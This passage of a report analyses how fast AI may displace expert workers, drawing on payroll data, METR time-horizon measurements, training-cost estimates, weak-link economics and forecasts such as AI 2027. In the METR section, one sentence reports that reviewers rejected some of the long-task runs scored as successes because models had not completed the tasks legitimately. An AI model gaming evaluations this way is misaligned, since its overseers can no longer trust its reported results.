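The payroll data also show narrower losses than that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a substantial fall in employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations, including software development. Pay for developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster after ChatGPT's release than pay for older developers, although the difference later shrank. This is surprising if employers wanted fewer young developers. One explanation is that firms mainly stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, which would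 raise average pay even if nobody got a rise.

Falling employment also has more competing explanations in software than in most fields. Technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and in 2022 a change in American tax law stopped companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the overall gap for young workers, and excluding technology firms narrows it only slightly, so these causes cannot explain the wider pattern. They could still explain part of the fall in software employment.

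Anthropic's workforce shows what may happen where AI adoption is deepest. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. The company produced more code per person, closed more sales per representative and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose as they adopted new tools, so better hiring cannot fully explain the gains.

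Human attention then became the limit. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior positions made up a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring, and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement. A growing company can hire more junior staff even as their share falls, so this is evidence that Anthropic's hiring preferences changed, not that junior workers were displaced.

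Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, apparently because students expect the job market to worsen. The fall is not evidence that jobs have already been lost. Students who decide against a computing degree at 18 are guessing what the labour market will be like four years later, perhaps from news reports. But their choices will affect later employment records. When the smaller classes graduate, the number of young developers may fall even if employers want as many as before. Starting salaries should help to distinguish the two causes, since a shortage of graduates would tend to raise them and a fall in demand would tend to lower them.

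### The pattern across professions

If AI models' planning and judgement carried over easily between professions, a model that reduced demand for programmers should soon reduce demand for lawyers, marketers and consultants too. Experienced staff would also be at risk, since employers pay them largely for their judgement. If models needed separate training for each profession, jobs should disappear first where AI developers had concentrated their efforts, and other professions should change little.

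The payroll gap is too widespread to fit the second pattern well. If AI is the cause, it has already affected many kinds of office work besides programming. But this breadth could come from pretraining rather than from programming skills carrying over to other work. Experienced workers show no similar gap, which is evidence against strong transfer, or at least against its having produced competence in whole roles by June 2026. Overall, the records best fit models that can do the routine, well-documented parts of many jobs.

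The payroll data end before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and employers may take years to reorganise after a model becomes capable. A better test would compare the date entry-level hiring began to fall in each profession with the date developers began training models for that profession. If hiring fell in several professions before any such training, and interest rates and hiring cycles could not explain the fall, transfer from general capability would be a strong candidate explanation. Economists have the hiring dates, but only the laboratories and their suppliers know most of the training dates.

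## Models and forecasts of the speed of displacement

The payroll records end in June 2026, so estimating how fast AI will displace experts after that requires modelling. Three delays must pass before AI reduces the number of people an employer needs for a job. The skill delay lasts until an AI model can do the work at all. The fitting delay lasts until somebody has connected the model to a firm's files, taught it the firm's procedures and tested it. The adoption delay lasts until the law lets the model do the work and employers have reorganised around it.

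| Delay | What takes the time | What transfer can save |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Building practice environments, collecting cases, training | Most of it, if skills carry over well |
| Fitting | Access to files, local procedures, trial runs | Some of it, if the model learns from a few corrections |
| Adoption | Licences, liability, contracts, redesigned jobs | Very little directly |

A pharmacy regulator will want evidence that a model dispenses safely, whether or not it learned from pharmacy exercises. A broadly capable model saves a little time on adoption, because a hospital that already uses it for billing has settled the contract and the data-protection rules before its pharmacists try it. Fitting the model to the work still takes considerable time. In November 2026, Hong found that even the most generally capable models did not meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

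The value of transfer depends on how long the other delays are. Suppose the skill and fitting delays are 6 months each and the adoption delay is 48 months. Transfer that removed the skill delay and halved the fitting delay would cut the total from 60 months to 51. If adoption took only 6 months, the same transfer would cut the total from 18 months to 9.

### A hundred occupations and twenty teams

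An illustration with invented figures shows how transfer could change the skill delay across an economy. Suppose 100 occupations each need six months of separate data work, and 20 teams work in parallel:

100 × 6 / 20 = 30 months

If transfer saves half the work, the teams cover all the occupations in 15 months. If it saves a third, they take 20 months. Researchers saved a similar share of computing time by training one small model on five fields together. If transfer saves all the work, a single release covers every occupation. Without any transfer, developers could still cut the time from 30 months to 15 by paying for 40 teams.

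Transfer also affects how much retraining helps. Without transfer, the teams make AI able to do 20 more occupations every six months, so a tax adviser who loses work could retrain for one that AI will not be able to do for another two years. With complete transfer, AI becomes able to do all 100 at once, and retraining for another of them offers little protection.

In every version, each occupation needs its data work only once. A medical school must start again with each new surgeon, but a developer can copy a trained system at once. Ngo makes this point in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, an interview with Filan, and describes copying a trained model as very cheap. Running the copies can still be expensive. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day,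 at list prices. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than most professionals earn. Even with access to a competent model, an employer could therefore find people cheaper for some work.

### What practice material costs

The prices that Barber and Denain collected can be used to estimate the cost of separate training for an occupation. A developer pays $200 to $2,000 for each task, plus about $20,000 for an imitation of a website or about $300,000 for a faithful imitation of a complex product such as Slack. One company estimates that developers also spend about $2,400 on computing for each task during training. The table assumes ten imitation programs and 1,000 tasks, the number Surge AI used to train a model in its simulated retailer.

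| Cost for one occupation | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 practice tasks | $0.2 million | $2 million |
| Ten imitation programs | $0.2 million | $3 million |
| Computing for training | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Total | $2.8 million | $7.4 million |

At these prices, tasks for 100 occupations would cost between $280 million and $740 million. Barber and Denain estimate that OpenAI will spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so a leading laboratory could easily afford them. But 1,000 tasks per occupation are probably far too few. Surge AI's model still failed most of the retailer's tasks after training, and nobody has published how many tasks a whole profession requires. With 10,000 tasks per occupation, the total would be between $2.6 billion and $4.7 billion. A laboratory that wants to keep the material from its competitors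 pays four to five times as much.

Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for work that developers can simulate. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage the people who write the tasks and to check their work. Graders also need many revisions before models stop finding ways to score well without doing the task. These problems limit how many teams a developer can usefully add. No price list covers work that depends on how a real client or judge will react, and the same problems are no easier to solve there.

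### METR's time horizon

METR's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks first, to establish how long each one takes a person. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

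chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for a task, *H* is the model's horizon, and *β* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the model's chance of success is one half. This is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

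If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be

*H* = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*)

where *H*₀ is the horizon at the start. METR (2026) put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Progress has been faster since then. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives 3.6 months as the latest figure and about one working week as the horizon of GPT-6 Astra. The formula fits that jump fairly well. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. Ten months later, when GPT-6 Astra appeared, the formula would predict about 34 hours (5 × 2^(10/3.6)).

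The longest horizons are the least certain. In the set of tasks that METR introduced in January 2026, 31 tasks took people more than eight hours, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on such long tasks, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that had counted as successes, because the model had not completed the task legitimately. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

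In his 2022 interview with Filan, Ngo guessed that each tenfold increase in task duration would be about equally hard to achieve. Going from a week to a couple of months, for example, would not be much harder than going from a day to a week. If the doubling time is constant, every tenfold increase takes the same time, about 12 months at the latest rate. That is consistent with Ngo's guess if developers' effort also stays the same. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship between task length and difficulty on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as Ngo expected, although few tasks were as long as the weeks and months he had in mind.

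If the trend continues, models will go from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours) in about 20 months. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would take more than three years.

### How far other fields lag behind software

METR's tasks come mostly from programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other fields it has found similar exponential trends at different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If another field's horizon doubles at the same rate as software's, its lag is

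lag = *d* × log₂(software horizon / the other field's horizon)

| The other field's horizon | Lag if horizons double every 3.6 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of software's | 12 months | 23 months |
| A hundredth | 24 months | 47 months |
| A thousandth | 36 months | 70 months |

Even a very large gap would close in a few years under these assumptions. If models could only do 24-minute tasks in a field in autumn 2026, they would be able to do tasks that take a working week by autumn 2028. But if the shared growth comes from developers training models for each field, models may improve more slowly in a field that developers neglect.

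The formula also needs tasks with a measurable time horizon, and tasks that depend on judgement may not have one. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's measurements to more open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. A competent researcher could sketch an evaluation in much less than a week, so task length isn't the only thing that makes work hard for a model.

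### Shorter horizons on real work

METR warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon cannot do eight hours of a professional's normal work. METR's completion times for humans come from people who are new to the task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are also self-contained and have results that a computer can check, and models do worse on messier tasks.

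OpenAI's internal figures suggest that the difference is large. The company estimates how often its agents complete, without human intervention, research tasks that staff delegate to them. The Rundown AI gives the success rates for March and October 2026, and fitting METR's curve to the two points for each month yields rough horizons.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
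| Tasks that take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon is a small fraction of a working week. It doubled about every five months, somewhat more slowly than on METR's tasks, while the 80 percent horizon barely changed. Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that estimates derived from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as the horizons inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. He concludes that forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on a misleading measure.

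Those ratios exaggerate the difference in ability. In October, doubling the length of a task lowered OpenAI's success rate by only 11 points, so a modest difference in success rate corresponds to a very large difference in horizon. Some delegated research tasks may also be impossible. If 15 percent were, an agent that completed 80 percent of the possible ones would succeed on only 68 percent of all tasks. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, which could have raised or lowered the results. Still, an employer who wants to leave work to a model needs it to be highly reliable on their own tasks, and Naam is right that METR's headline figure does not measure this.

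### The tasks that remain

A firm that uses AI for most of a job still has to do the rest. Suppose AI speeds up a share *a* of the work by a factor of *s*, including the time people spend directing and checking it, and leaves the other work unchanged. The formula for scientific projects, with the unchanged work in place of the experiments, then gives the speed-up of the whole job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

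If 80 percent of the work runs ten times faster, the whole job runs about 3.6 times faster. Of every 100 hours, 80 shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, for a total of 28.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | No limit |

A better model adds little in the first row, because people still do half the work. In the rows near the bottom, extending AI to the last few tasks matters more than making it faster. Transfer is therefore most valuable if it reaches these awkward last tasks, such as calming an angry client, for which developers would have little reason or data to train a model separately. Review is often one of them. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an October report in Ars Technica on a study of programmers, who produced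 more code with AI agents but did not ship more software, because human review offset the gains.

Economists call such models weak-link models because the slowest essential task limits total output. Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, applies similar reasoning to quality. A product's value depends on the quality of every task multiplied together, so one badly done task can ruin the rest.

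The O-ring model implies that automation can make the remaining workers more valuable. Suppose a project succeeds only if all ten of its tasks do, and each task succeeds 90 percent of the time. If a worker raises the success rate of one task to 95 percent, the project's chance of success rises by about 1.9 points (0.9⁹ × 0.05). If AI then raises the other nine to 99 percent, the worker's same improvement adds about 4.6 points (0.99⁹ × 0.05). An employer would have good reason to keep that worker and pay more for careful work, until AI can do the tenth task too.

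Displacement also depends on how much more people buy when a service gets cheaper. Suppose prices fall in proportion to the labour each unit needs, and every 1 percent fall in price raises demand by about *ε* percent. With a speed-up of *S*, employment changes by a factor of *S*^(*ε* − 1). For a speed-up of 3.6:

| Response of demand (*ε*) | Employment afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 (people buy the same amount) | 28% of the old level |
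| 0.5 | 53% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 190% |

The same technology could therefore nearly halve employment among tax advisers and increase it among programmers, if people want much more software but only a little more tax advice. The model leaves out the cost of running AI, which would keep prices higher. It also stops applying once AI can do the whole job, because extra demand then creates work for more copies of the AI.

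Evidence from AI research counts against the most restrictive weak-link views. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured improvement on clearly defined benchmarks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance likely explained most of the increase. By the speed-up formula, a tool could not nearly double a company's pace if the steps it left untouched took up much more than half the time. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a roughly twofold speed-up rules out the strong bottlenecks that some economists had proposed, but adds that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Outsiders will find METR's evidence hard to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

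### What forecasters expect, and why

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow adoption to be the main limit on the speed of displacement. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argued that AI would transform the economy over decades, as earlier general technologies did. When factories electrified, owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose much later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected many people to move into specifying and supervising the work that AI does. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks.

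The Danish records show wide adoption and steady earnings, which fits this view. But adoption may be faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. A law firm that reorganises around AI doesn't need a new building, and a new firm can start with AI agents and take clients from firms that reorganise slowly.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. It is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates its own development and soon surpasses people at everything. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define it roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to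 automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. They calculate that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. This result had a chance of less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model. Several simple extrapolations, including one of the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

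These extrapolations all concern AI research, a field where laboratories have unusual amounts of data and a strong incentive to train their models well. For automation to spread from AI research to all white-collar work within months, an automated researcher would have to overcome the shortage of feedback in fields such as politics and management, or its skills would have to carry over to them. The group's forecast is also about what AI will be able to do. A model that could do every office job by the end of 2027 would end the skill delay, but most of the adoption delay might remain. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about jobs in 2028 even if the AI Futures Project is right about capability.

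Its forecasts have moved a long way within a year, although the milestones differ slightly:

| Date of forecast | Expected milestone |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Daniel Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Eli Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a superhuman AI researcher a 50 percent chance before 2029 |
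| November 2026 | All the forecasters think one likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change partly to faster growth in METR's time horizons and partly to the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. By August the group was less satisfied with time horizons as a guide. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said they did not know what horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives quickly, but a forecast that moves by a year or more in three months should have wide error bars.

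Five days before the November forecast, Lee wrote that he did not expect AI to cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028. His reason is the sim-to-real gap. Where developers cannot simulate clients well, they would have to pay people for training data, or deploy models that don't yet work very well and let them improve by trial and error. Both are slower and more expensive than training in simulation.

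In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel treats learning from deployment as the likely way forward. He sketches a scenario for the end of 2027 in which AI improves mainly through its work for users, and each copy's experience benefits the others. In his view, the laboratories now waste that experience, because the 30 to 50 percent of their computing power that serves users does almost nothing to improve the model.

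If Patel is right, a model would learn commercial negotiation by negotiating, so cautious law firms would slow both their own adoption and the model's progress in law. Professions that adopted AI early would generate the experience that improves it, and the gaps between professions could widen for a while. Strong transfer between professions would weaken this effect, because experience in sales would also improve the model's work in law.

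### Surveys of experts

Survey respondents give very different dates depending on the question. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. It put the 50 percent date for full automation of every occupation at 2116.

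An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates for tasks and occupations should be close together. Respondents may have imagined only the skill delay when asked about tasks, and thought of customers, laws and whole roles when asked about occupations. A survey that produces dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event is a weak guide to either date. The survey is also from 2023, and AI has advanced greatly since then. Respondents' date for tasks was already 13 years earlier than in a similar survey one year before.

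People who work with the strongest models value them highly. The Rundown AI describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median respondent said they would trade 40 percent of their team's headcount, though the question was hypothetical.

### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts are now old enough to check, though most of them concern capability.

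| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027* (April 2025): 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI has annualised revenue of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Survey of forecasters: 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025 | 81% |
| Ajeya Cotra (January 2026): a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by autumn |
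| OpenAI (autumn 2025): an automated "research intern" by September 2026 | Reached, by OpenAI's own measurements |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was much closer than a forecast of little change would have been.

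Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the other direction. The middle 60 percent of her forecast ran from 15 to 40 hours, with a horizon of one working week at the upper edge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded within two months that her estimate looked much too low, after METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The interval around that measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so such forecasts are hard to score.

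OpenAI set a looser target, a research intern, which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system can meet that definition and still fail often, as OpenAI's agents did in October on about two-thirds of the tasks that take people four to eight hours. The company's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, will be more demanding.

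The best-known displacement forecast whose deadline has passed did badly. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists, who, besides reading scans, advise other doctors, perform procedures and take responsibility for their reports. Hinton was extrapolating from software that learned to read particular kinds of image. A general model might take over more of the job, but its adoption would still be delayed in a profession where mistakes can kill patients.
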